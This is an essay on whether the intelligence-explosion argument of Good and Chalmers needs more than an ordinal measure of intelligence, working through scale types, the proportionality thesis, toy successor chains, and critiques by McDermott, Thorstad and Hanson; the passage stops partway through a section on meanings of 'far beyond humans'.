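# Ordinal comparison of AI generations and the need for a common capability scale

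## The argument that each AI system will build a better one

An intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design more intelligent AI systems, which design still more intelligent ones, until machines are far more intelligent than any human. The argument for it combines a claim about order (each system will be better than the one that built it) with a claim about distance (the sequence will end far beyond humans). Whether the first claim supports the second depends on what sort of quantity intelligence is and how people could measure it in both humans and machines.

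The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

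The phrase "even better machines" could mean machines better than human designs or machines better than the one that designs them. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for the second in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to the one after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a successor chain, a sequence of AI systems each better than the one before it.

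The two versions also start at different levels of intelligence. Good defines his first machine as one that already far surpasses every human, so he assumes part of the increase at the outset. Chalmers starts with a machine that is merely more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so any further increase has to come from the machines that follow.

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers speed up the AI systems that design computers. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the newest machines. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physical limits did not intervene. He stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does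 not count as a gain in intelligence. The argument therefore cannot measure intelligence by computing speed, for which "twice as fast" has a plain meaning, and needs another unit.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses three terms for levels of machine intelligence. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is far beyond the human level. As a yardstick he suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows:

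1. There will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers attaches a time limit to each premise. AI will come "before long", meaning within centuries, and each later step will come "soon after", meaning within decades. These limits are deliberately loose. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, whereas Chalmers in 2010 thought it only somewhat more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100.

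Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision by people or machines not to continue. The term does not cover everything that might prevent AI++, since the conclusion would then be nearly trivial. If the builder lacks the ability to make a better system, the argument fails, because inability does not count as a defeater.

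He gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so human engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

Premise 2 relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because past a certain point, making the copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. Chalmers thinks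 that AI will come either from an extendible method or from a method that soon leads to an extendible one.

An AI at the level of an average human could improve and still be less intelligent than the most intelligent human. To reach AI+, the improvements have to cover the whole range between the two. This may well be a modest requirement, but showing that the method can be improved is not enough to show that the requirement will be met.

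### The step from AI+ to AI++

Premise 3 carries Good's reasoning, and Chalmers breaks it into smaller parts. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator, which may be a human or a machine. The difference in intelligence between AI₁ and AI₀ is δ (the Greek letter delta). One system is "significantly more intelligent" than another if it is ahead by at least δ. From there on, AIₙ₊₁ is any AI that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument for premise 3 has three premises of its own:

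- (i) If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- (ii) Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will, absent defeaters, be an AIₙ₊₁.
- (iii) If the sequence continues through every n, there will be AI++.

Premise (i) is true by definition. Premise (ii) depends on the definitions and on the substantive claim that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than its creator, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that its creator can create.

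To illustrate the induction, suppose that AI₀ scores 100 and AI₁ scores 105 on an invented scale, so that δ is 5. AI₀ built AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can build scores at least 105. Since AI₁ is 5 points ahead of AI₀, the claim about design ability implies that the best system AI₁ can build is at least 5 points ahead of the best AI₀ can build. AI₁ can therefore build a system that scores at least 110. Absent defeaters it will do so, and that system is AI₂. By the same steps, AI₂ builds an AI₃ that scores at least 115, and in general AIₙ scores at least 100 + 5n. If AI++ begins at 1,000, the chain reaches it by AI₁₈₀ at the latest.

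The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will approach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers answered that the definitions already exclude this, because a system counts as AIₙ₊₁ only if it improves on AIₙ by at least δ. This is logically correct, but the argument now needs a reason to believe that systems will keep producing increases of at least δ, whereas Good's wording required only better machines.

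Chalmers gives less support for premise (iii). He derives it from the claim that a sequence of systems, each significantly more intelligent than the last, will eventually contain a superintelligence. This claim nearly restates the premise. He concedes that someone could deny it, and that whether the whole argument succeeds depends on which intelligence measure one uses.

He gives a separate reason for expecting the steps to come quickly, which is that AI+ systems will probably run on hardware much faster than the human brain. This affects when AI++ arrives, but not the size of the steps.

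### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers considers the claim about design ability the most crucial assumption in the argument. He calls it a proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, or rises in a certain way, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. In his reply, he restated it as the claim that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

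Chalmers allows the argument to restrict the thesis to one particular value of δ, one class of systems, and a limited number of generations (he mentions 100), provided that this many increases of δ are enough to cover the distance to superintelligence.

He lists several ways the thesis could be false. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, so that a 10% increase in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or intelligence may be a poor guide to design ability, so a more intelligent system need not be a better designer.

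His main evidence on the other side comes from human beings. He suggests that the difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He therefore expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to produce a gain of more than 10% in the next generation. The example supports the view that better designers make better things, but it is much weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. The thesis requires a single unit for measuring both designers and their designs, and nobody has measured Turing's lead over an average person in the same unit as the difference between what they designed. The computers of Turing's time were also no more intelligent than he was, so the example doesn't show a designer building something more intelligent than itself.

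A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody of the argument that each AI system will build a better one. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teachers can teach other teachers, a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers, who reports the parody, found it worth thinking about. He doubts that we know how to train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching. He also expects limits on the human brain's capacity to bring diminishing returns. Designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects, but because the two arguments have the same form, a defender of the original has to show the difference with facts about how AI design works.

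Chalmers wrote in the reply that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on either.

### What the argument assumes about intelligence

The argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Chalmers acknowledges that the terms AI+ and AI++ would make no sense otherwise. For most of the argument he also assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system. This is a much stronger assumption, because it gives each system a number that can be added and subtracted, while a comparison only requires knowing which of two systems is more intelligent.

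He takes seriously the doubts about whether intelligence is a single property. Many psychologists accept a general factor of intelligence, *g*, that correlates with many cognitive abilities in humans. Others hold that no single property deserves to be called intelligence. Even if *g* is real in humans, it may not extend to machines, where abilities that correlate in people may vary independently. He also offers a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with a specific capacity, such as programming ability.

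Chalmers sets aside whether intelligent behaviour requires consciousness or understanding by stipulating that only behaviour counts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried instead that any measure humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an intelligence explosion on it would still be important. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrelevance, but it leaves open whether equal steps on the measure stand for equal gains in anything.

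### Kinds of scale

What we can infer from a number depends on the kind of scale it belongs to. The standard classification of scales came from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years without agreement. Stevens (1946) answered in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. We can identify the kind of scale by asking how its numbers could change and still serve their purpose.

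On a nominal scale, the simplest kind, numbers are only labels, like the numbers on football players' shirts. On all the other kinds, the order of the numbers also has meaning.

**Ordinal scales** show only which of two things has more of a property. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that one runner beat another but not whether the gap was a second or a minute. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 10, 25 and 400 is an order-preserving rescaling, which loses no information because the order stays the same. Stevens's own example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals.

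**Interval scales** also allow comparison of differences. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is half as large as the step from 20 °C to 40 °C. In Fahrenheit the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 104, so the steps are 18 and 36, and the first is still half the second. But the zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as 10 °C, just as 68 is not twice 50. One can multiply all the values by a positive constant and add another constant without losing information.

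**Ratio scales** have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres, feet or inches. Multiplying every value by a positive constant is the only change that preserves these ratios.

Interval and ratio scales are both called cardinal because they show more than order. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same classification to AI, and the last column of the table follows its examples. The capability score in the interval row is hypothetical. It would come from item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychological testing that infer an underlying ability from answers to test questions.

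| Scale | What one can say | Harmless changes | Everyday example | AI example (Perrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A has more than B | Any that keeps the order | Finishing places | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | The gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius | Hypothetical capability score |
| Ratio | A has twice as much as B | Multiply by a positive constant | Length | Training time, energy use |

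The AI quantities in the ratio row are resources that go into a system, not measures of its capability. A model that took twice as much energy to train is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

Stevens listed intelligence among the attributes that psychologists assess on ordinal scales designed to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, observing that such human attributes usually vary over a range that is small compared with the amount everyone has, much as everyday temperatures all lie well above absolute zero. This is sensible for comparing people with one another, but an argument that runs from a mouse through the most intelligent human to AI++ extends both below and above the human range.

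Different parts of the argument for AI++ need different scales. The claim that AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator needs only an ordinal scale, as does the definition of AI+, which requires a system to be above the top human by any amount. The use of δ needs at least an interval scale, because it treats the gap between AI₁₀₀ and AI₁₀₁ as no smaller than the gap between AI₀ and AI₁. A "10% increase in intelligence" needs a ratio scale. The definition of AI++ compares the gap between a mouse and a human with the gap between a human and a machine, a comparison that has no meaning on an ordinal scale.

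The premise that a better designer will build a better machine sounds obvious, and it concerns only the order of the machines. The conclusion that a chain of successors leads to AI++ also depends on how far capability rises along the chain. It is still an open question what else must be true about the size of the steps, and about the scale used to measure them, for the conclusion to follow.

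## What "each successor is better" proves without a scale

Suppose we know only that each system in a successor chain is better than the one before it. If "better" is transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then every later system is better than every earlier one. So once one system is AI+, meaning more intelligent than the most intelligent human, every system after it is too.

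If we know only that each system is better than the last, we can't tell how capable the systems will become. They might leave humans far behind, or they might pass the most intelligent human by a tiny margin and keep improving forever without getting much further ahead. A chain that starts below human level might never pass humans. Chalmers notes that the path to AI++ could in principle start with a system far less intelligent than a human, if it can design more intelligent systems. His mechanism allows for this, but from the order alone, the chain could equally level off at the intelligence of a dog.

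### One chain on three scales

If each system in a chain makes half as many errors on a long test as its predecessor, and generation 0 gets every question wrong, then generation 1 gets half of them wrong, generation 2 a quarter, and generation n a fraction 1/2ⁿ.

Suppose each system gets 1 point for taking the test, plus the fraction of questions it answers correctly. Generation n then scores 2 − 1/2ⁿ, so the scores run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each system scores higher than the last, but none reaches 2.

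We could instead count the average number of questions a system attempts per error. If its accuracy score is x, its error rate is 2 − x, so it makes one error every 1/(2 − x) questions. The same chain now runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Generation 7, at 128, is the first to pass 100.

Or we could count how many times the error rate has halved since generation 0, and add 1 so that the chain again starts at 1. This score runs 1, 2, 3, 4, rising by the same amount each generation.

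All three scores put the systems in the same order, so each is an order-preserving rescaling of the others. All three are also reasonable measures. A teacher would report accuracy, while an engineer interested in how long a system runs between failures would count questions per error. Depending on the measure, scores level off, climb steadily or double with every generation, and knowing only that each system is better than the last gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions. The same holds for any endless chain, because one can always assign its members increasing scores that stay below 2, or scores that double.

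The rescaling formula 1/(2 − x) is undefined when x is 2, the accuracy score of a system that makes no errors. If such a system is possible, it is better than every system in the chain on any scale that keeps the order. Order can therefore show that a chain stays below a particular system, but not how far below.

The choice between such scales comes up in arguments about real AI systems. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *rebooting the singularity*, a commenter objected to the assumption that the number of "AI researchers" grows in proportion to effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms), because by OpenAI's own account, linear increases in accuracy require exponential increases in compute. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in compute but linear when measured in accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%.

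### Steps that shrink

On the accuracy score, the increases shrink towards a limit, as in McDermott's objection in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper, describes the same pattern, noting that if each generation improves by only half as much as the last, the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

Chalmers replies that only a gain of at least δ counts as the next step. We can test this on the chain above by treating generation 0 as the creator and generation 1 as AI₁. On the accuracy score, δ is 0.5. Generation 2 is only 0.25 ahead of generation 1, so it does not qualify as AI₂, and neither does anything else that generation 1 can build. The sequence ends at AI₁, although better systems keep appearing for ever. On questions per error, δ is 1 and the next two gaps are 2 and 4. Every generation qualifies,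 so the sequence never ends.

The machines are identical in both cases, but the premise that every AIₙ will be followed by an AIₙ₊₁ is false on one score and true on the other. So the reply depends on the scale. Even on a suitable scale, it only turns McDermott's doubt about shrinking steps into a doubt about whether a next system that is δ better will exist. Chalmers accepts that someone could question this, and says only that the formal point about limits gives no reason to.

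McDermott also argues that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that a method only has to work long enough to get from AI to AI+, after which he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods. He also considers whether gradual improvement might get stuck on a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve. He thinks this unlikely because designs can vary along so many dimensions, and because designers can also jump to promising designs that are quite different from the current one. This is a fair reason to expect better systems to keep appearing. However, each system could be better than the last while the total improvement stays small, and a search that only checks whether each new design is better than the old one does not measure how capable the designs have become.

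Chalmers also answers those who think algorithms are close to their limit. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and suggests it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. The comparison of speeds has a unit, because time has a true zero, and five years is about 158 million seconds. But Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, and he claims only that such a system would be very close to AI++.

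### When shrinking steps still add up

Shrinking steps do not always approach a limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points to the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, in which every term is smaller than the last but the sum eventually exceeds any number. The sum grows slowly, first exceeding 10 at the 12,367th term.

Steady progress also produces shrinking steps when it is measured on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are separated by gaps of 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29, and later gaps keep shrinking roughly like the terms of the harmonic series. Someone who saw only these gaps might conclude that progress was running out, even though it was constant on the original scale.

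Percentages make the differences easy to see, as long as there is a ratio scale on which to calculate them:

- If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.
- If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, the total gain is about 21%, however many generations follow.
- If the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n, there is no upper limit. A hundredfold increase takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation per second, that is about 140 times the present age of the universe.

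Both shrinking sequences start with 10% and 5%, so someone who had observed only two generations could not tell which was under way. Even the sequence with no upper limit does not help a defender of the intelligence explosion, who needs AI++ to arrive within decades.

There may also be ceilings that no chain can pass. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which models the growth of an AI's intelligence or efficiency, distinguishes several:

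- limits of intelligence itself, since even an optimal reasoner would not know everything or be able to do everything
- limits of the hardware paradigm, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows
- limits of the algorithmic paradigm, since the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same computing power
- earlier limits, which come from the particular AI that starts the process.

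A ceiling of any of these kinds is a fact about order, because it means that no system of a certain sort is better than some level. It does not establish whether that level is just above the most intelligent human or far above. *The Singularity May Be Near* suggests that the limits may be too remote to matter in practice, and Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what is possible. Both judgements are about distance, so neither follows from the fact that better systems exist.

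*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that there may be a maximum speed of improvement, either in absolute terms or as a percentage. Defining either limit requires more than an ordinal scale.

### What Chalmers concedes about the measure

Chalmers writes that if the argument succeeds on some measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. In the earlier chain, which scores 100, 105 and 110, every step equals δ. The natural logarithms of these scores rise by 0.0488 and then by 0.0465, so on the logarithmic scale δ is 0.0488 and the chain breaks at the second step, which is smaller.

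His remedy is to consider only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence, so that a very high score corresponds to what we would ordinarily call far beyond human. This excludes some scales. Most people would say the gap between a mouse and an average person is larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein, so a measure that reversed this would be a poor one. If people can compare gaps this way with any reliability, they have more than an ordinal scale.

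Our intuitions about intelligence come from animals and people, but the argument requires a scale for machines that surpass both. Suppose that some measure fits all our intuitions, and that the most intelligent human scores 200 on it. We could leave every score up to 200 as it is and squeeze all the higher scores between 200 and 201. Mice, apes, average people and Einstein would keep their scores. A chain of successors might leave humans far behind on the old measure, but it could never get more than 1 point ahead on the new one. We can't choose between the two measures using intuitions about existing creatures, and nobody has tested intuitions about the gap between AI₅₀ and AI₅₁.

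Chalmers also concedes that any number of increases by δ might fail to add up to the difference between AI+ and AI++. But if intelligence is a real number and δ is greater than zero, enough steps of δ will exceed any finite difference (the Archimedean property). Anyone who raises this objection must therefore believe that AI++ is not just a finite amount further along the same line. For example, no amount of extra typing speed adds up to a good novel, and intelligence might work the same way.

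A simpler problem is that there may not be enough steps in the time available. The economist Robin Hanson argued that the conclusion about AI++ was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is already growing on its own. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade (the Flynn effect). Chalmers replied that 300 years at that rate would add about 90 points, reaching AI+ at best. So by his reckoning, thirty equal steps in the right direction can fall well short of AI++.

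To rule out the objection that steps of δ may not add up, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and defining AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If every generation is at least 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are then enough by definition. He adds that 100 times the human level, on the chosen measure, must be something we would reasonably call superintelligence. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A voice recorder can repeat far more than 700, so it exceeds the human level more than a hundredfold on this measure of memory, but no one considers it superintelligent.

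Someone who questioned Chalmers at a talk later complained, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that we would need to measure intelligence quantitatively to tell AI from AI+ or AI++. This is half right. Ranking systems is enough to identify AI+, but to tell AI+ from AI++ we need to know how far ahead a system is, or else define "far beyond" without using a quantity.

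### The formal version of the argument

Chalmers's version of the argument for a specific capacity, rather than intelligence, makes the numerical assumptions explicit. It uses parameters, which are functions that assign a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter G measures a capacity, such as programming ability, if one system has a higher G than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. A system's G′ is the highest G among the systems it can create. H stands for a capacity people care about, such as some kind of reasoning ability.

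Chalmers then defines two ways in which one parameter can track another within a class of systems:

- G **strictly tracks** H if, whenever system a has a higher G than system b, H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). A system with twice the G has at least twice the H.
- G **loosely tracks** H if, for every number y, there is a number x such that all systems with G above x have H above y (and there are such systems). A large enough G always brings any level of H, however slowly.

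G is self-amplifying relative to humans if humans can create a system with a higher G than their own and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from humans. A system is downstream from humans if it comes from them through a series of creations, each with a higher G than the one before.

The argument has two premises. G is self-amplifying relative to us, and G loosely tracks H in the systems downstream from us. The proof then runs as follows:

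1. Let AI₀ be us. We can create a system AI₁ with a higher G. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. (In the informal argument δ was a difference.)
2. AI₁ has δ times our G. By strict tracking, it has at least δ times our G′.
3. Our G′ is at least G(AI₁), because we created AI₁. So AI₁ can create a system AI₂ whose G is at least δ × G(AI₁).
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors. Absent defeaters, AIₙ has at least δⁿ times our G, which exceeds any number once n is large enough.
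5. By loose tracking, H also exceeds any number.

The steps are valid, but what they establish depends on the definition of "measures", which concerns only order. Chalmers remarks in parentheses that one might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the capacity. Without that requirement, if G measures a capacity, so does any order-preserving rescaling of G with positive values.

Suppose that each system in the test-taking chain can create the next one and nothing better. The G′ of a system is then the G of its successor.

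| | Questions per error | Halvings score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations 0 to 3 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 |
| Can each system create a better one? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is every step at least as large as the first? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does G strictly track G′? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the score rise without limit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| First generation to score at least 100 | 7 | 99 | Never |

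Only the ability to create a better system is the same in every column, because it depends only on order. Strict tracking differs across columns, as a comparison of generations 0 and 1 shows. On questions per error, G and G′ both double, G from 1 to 2 and G′ from 2 to 4. On the halvings score, G also doubles from 1 to 2, but G′ rises from 2 to 3, a factor of only 1.5. On the accuracy score, G grows by a factor of 1.5 and G′ by a factor of about 1.17.

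The halvings score is a logarithmic rescaling of questions per error. It breaks the premise that each generation improves by a fixed ratio, so Chalmers's proof no longer works. His numerical conclusion is still true because the score rises without limit, although it takes 99 generations to reach 100 instead of 7. On the accuracy score, which is a bounded rescaling, the conclusion is false too, because no generation scores above 2 and "arbitrarily high values" never appear. Whether the conclusion holds therefore depends partly on the choice of numbers.

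Strict tracking still holds if we multiply every score by a positive constant or square every score. But squaring turns 1, 2, 4, 8 into 1, 4, 16, 64, and the chain now passes 100 at generation 4. Subtracting a constant can break strict tracking. If we subtract 0.5 from every score, the chain runs 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, so G triples between generations 0 and 1 while G′ grows by a factor of only 2.33. An interval scale such as Celsius, whose zero is arbitrary, is therefore not enough for the premise.

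Loose tracking is much less demanding. It still holds under any order-preserving rescaling of G, because it only requires that H be high beyond some level of G. It can fail if we rescale H to have a ceiling, because no amount of G will produce an H of 3 on a scale that stops at 2. We can avoid this problem by stating the condition in purely ordinal terms: for every system in the class, there is a level of G beyond which all systems have more H than that system does.

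Loose tracking alone does not make the argument work. It implies that systems with high enough G will have high H, but not that the chain of successors will reach that level of G. Strict tracking was supposed to ensure this by preventing the chain from stalling at a lower level.

Chalmers might answer that he needs only one parameter on which strict tracking holds and that others do no harm, but such a parameter is too easy to find. In any single endless line of systems, each better than the one that built it, we can assign the number 2ⁿ to the nth system. This parameter orders the systems correctly, strictly tracks its own G′ and rises without limit, even if the improvements are too small for anyone to notice. A "hundredfold increase in G" then means only that seven generations have passed. For it to mean more, G has to be a measure that people have some reason to use before they look at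 the line, and the evidence for strict tracking has to come from that measure.

His examples partly do this. He suggests programming ability for G and a specific reasoning ability for H, and programs do have measurable properties, such as how often they fail. He also lets G track the capacity to create systems with H instead of H itself. For instance, more design ability may not make a system happier, but it may make the system better at creating happy ones.

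As in the informal argument, the premises need to hold only for one class of systems and a limited number of generations. If H must rise a hundredfold and this requires a thousandfold increase in G, the number of generations is the logarithm of 1,000 to base δ, which is 73 when δ is 1.1. This figure counts steps of a fixed ratio, so the argument still needs a ratio scale even when the number of generations is limited.

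### Naming the quantity that grows

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows Eden and colleagues in requiring a singularity hypothesis to specify a quantity and to claim that this quantity's growth will accelerate and cause a discontinuity in human history. He chooses general intelligence as the quantity and grants, for the sake of argument, that the concept is coherent and applies to machines.

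Thorstad makes one exception. When somebody claims that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, he thinks it fair to ask what "intelligence" means. The meaning has to make the claim true and also let it support the case for a singularity. The number matches Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacities double about every two years, since 25 doublings in fifty years give a factor of 33,554,432. It may well describe growth in computer hardware, but we need a further reason to call that growth in intelligence.

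Thorstad also distinguishes relative from absolute growth. Going from 1 to 2 units is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, and the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, because its percentage rate is constant. Neither comparison is meaningful on an ordinal scale. In the test-taking example, questions per error accelerate in absolute terms, the halvings score grows at a constant absolute rate, and the accuracy score slows down in both absolute and relative terms.

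Even with a good scale, steady percentage growth need not be explosive. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially without making its owner unimaginably rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years.

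Many models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad reports that in one model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Taking logarithms does not remove the infinity, since the logarithm also becomes infinite at 18 months. A bounded rescaling does remove it, so although the infinity is more robust than an exponential curve, it still depends on the units in which the model measures intelligence.

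World population shows the advantage of a quantity with a clear unit. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. We can tell that the model was wrong because we know how to count people. A forecast that intelligence will become infinite in 18 months is much harder to check if nobody has defined a unit of intelligence.

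Evidence for diminishing returns has the same limitation. Thorstad argues that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field progresses. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into it. These figures support the expectation that improving AI will get harder, though the chip example shows that output can keep doubling if effort grows fast enough. But they measure drugs, dollars and chip capacities rather than intelligence, so Thorstad's demand for a quantity applies to sceptics too.

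Chalmers's evidence for proportionality has a related weakness. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, this evidence supports proportionality only at some points, but the argument needs it to hold throughout. The summary adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. In the formal version these are G and G′, and whether one tracks the other is an empirical question.

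A defender can respond to Thorstad by choosing a narrower quantity than general intelligence, such as programming ability, which is easier to measure. Thorstad acknowledges that the argument may be possible without the concept of general intelligence. But the narrower the quantity, the more the conclusion depends on its connection with H, the capacities that make the explosion matter.

### Tools, teachers and "betterness"

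People have applied the reasoning of the intelligence explosion to other things that improve themselves, partly to mock it. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of blog posts mostly from 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagree about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson asks readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to hide its improvements and keep improving the tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

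He points out that tools for improving other tools are common. Sometimes conditions are especially good and a group of tools improves rapidly, but such bursts usually run out. He counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson observes that the tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He thinks a good tool takes thousands of small insights from a large community, not just a few brilliant ideas.

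Hardly anyone disputes that Engelbart's tools were better than what came before. He used them to make more tools, yet this did not lead to runaway improvement. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, replied that what matters is "recursivity", the speed at which the output of a process becomes an input to it. He thinks that this, together with the way advantages accumulate, explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. An AI that designs a better AI changes the designer, whereas the mouse did not change its users' brains. This is a good reason to expect a stronger feedback loop from AI than from office tools. It is also a claim about how much each step adds to the next, which is a claim of proportionality and does not follow from the order alone.

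The "superteacher" parody, in which teachers train ever better teachers, has a similar gap. The best reply is that AI designers, unlike teachers, can alter the hardware and architecture of the systems they improve. This would raise or remove the ceiling that human brains impose, but we still would not know how quickly AI would improve or where it would stop.

Hanson also produced a more abstract parody, the "betterness explosion", in which somebody discovers a general theory of betterness. They use it to make themselves better, which helps them improve the theory, and soon everything is much better. The story is absurd because "better" does not name one property. What makes a cup of tea better has nothing to do with what makes a car better, so no single mechanism could improve both, and it would be pointless to ask how much betterness a car has compared with a cup of tea. Hanson considers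 a general theory of intelligence nearly as empty as a general theory of betterness.

That comparison goes too far if some mechanisms support many kinds of intelligent behaviour at once. Better memory or faster learning might help a system with chemistry, chess and programming, while nothing comparable improves both tea and cars. Intelligence would then be a more promising quantity than betterness. How promising depends on whether these abilities rise together in machines, and finding out requires measuring each one separately.

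## What "far beyond humans" means and what each meaning requires

Chalmers's published article defines AI, AI+ and AI++, though a writer for the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained after hearing him speak that he refused to define them. His definition of AI++ is only one of several meanings that people give to "far beyond humans". Some compare the gap between humans and machines with another gap, some name a multiple of human intelligence, and others describe something that a superintelligent system could do. These meanings need different kinds of scale, so a successor chain may satisfy one but not another.

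### A gap as large as the one between a mouse and a human

Chalmers counts a system as AI++ if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some measure, the most intelligent human 10 and a new system 20. The system is AI++ because it is 10 points ahead of the human, who is 9 points ahead of the mouse.

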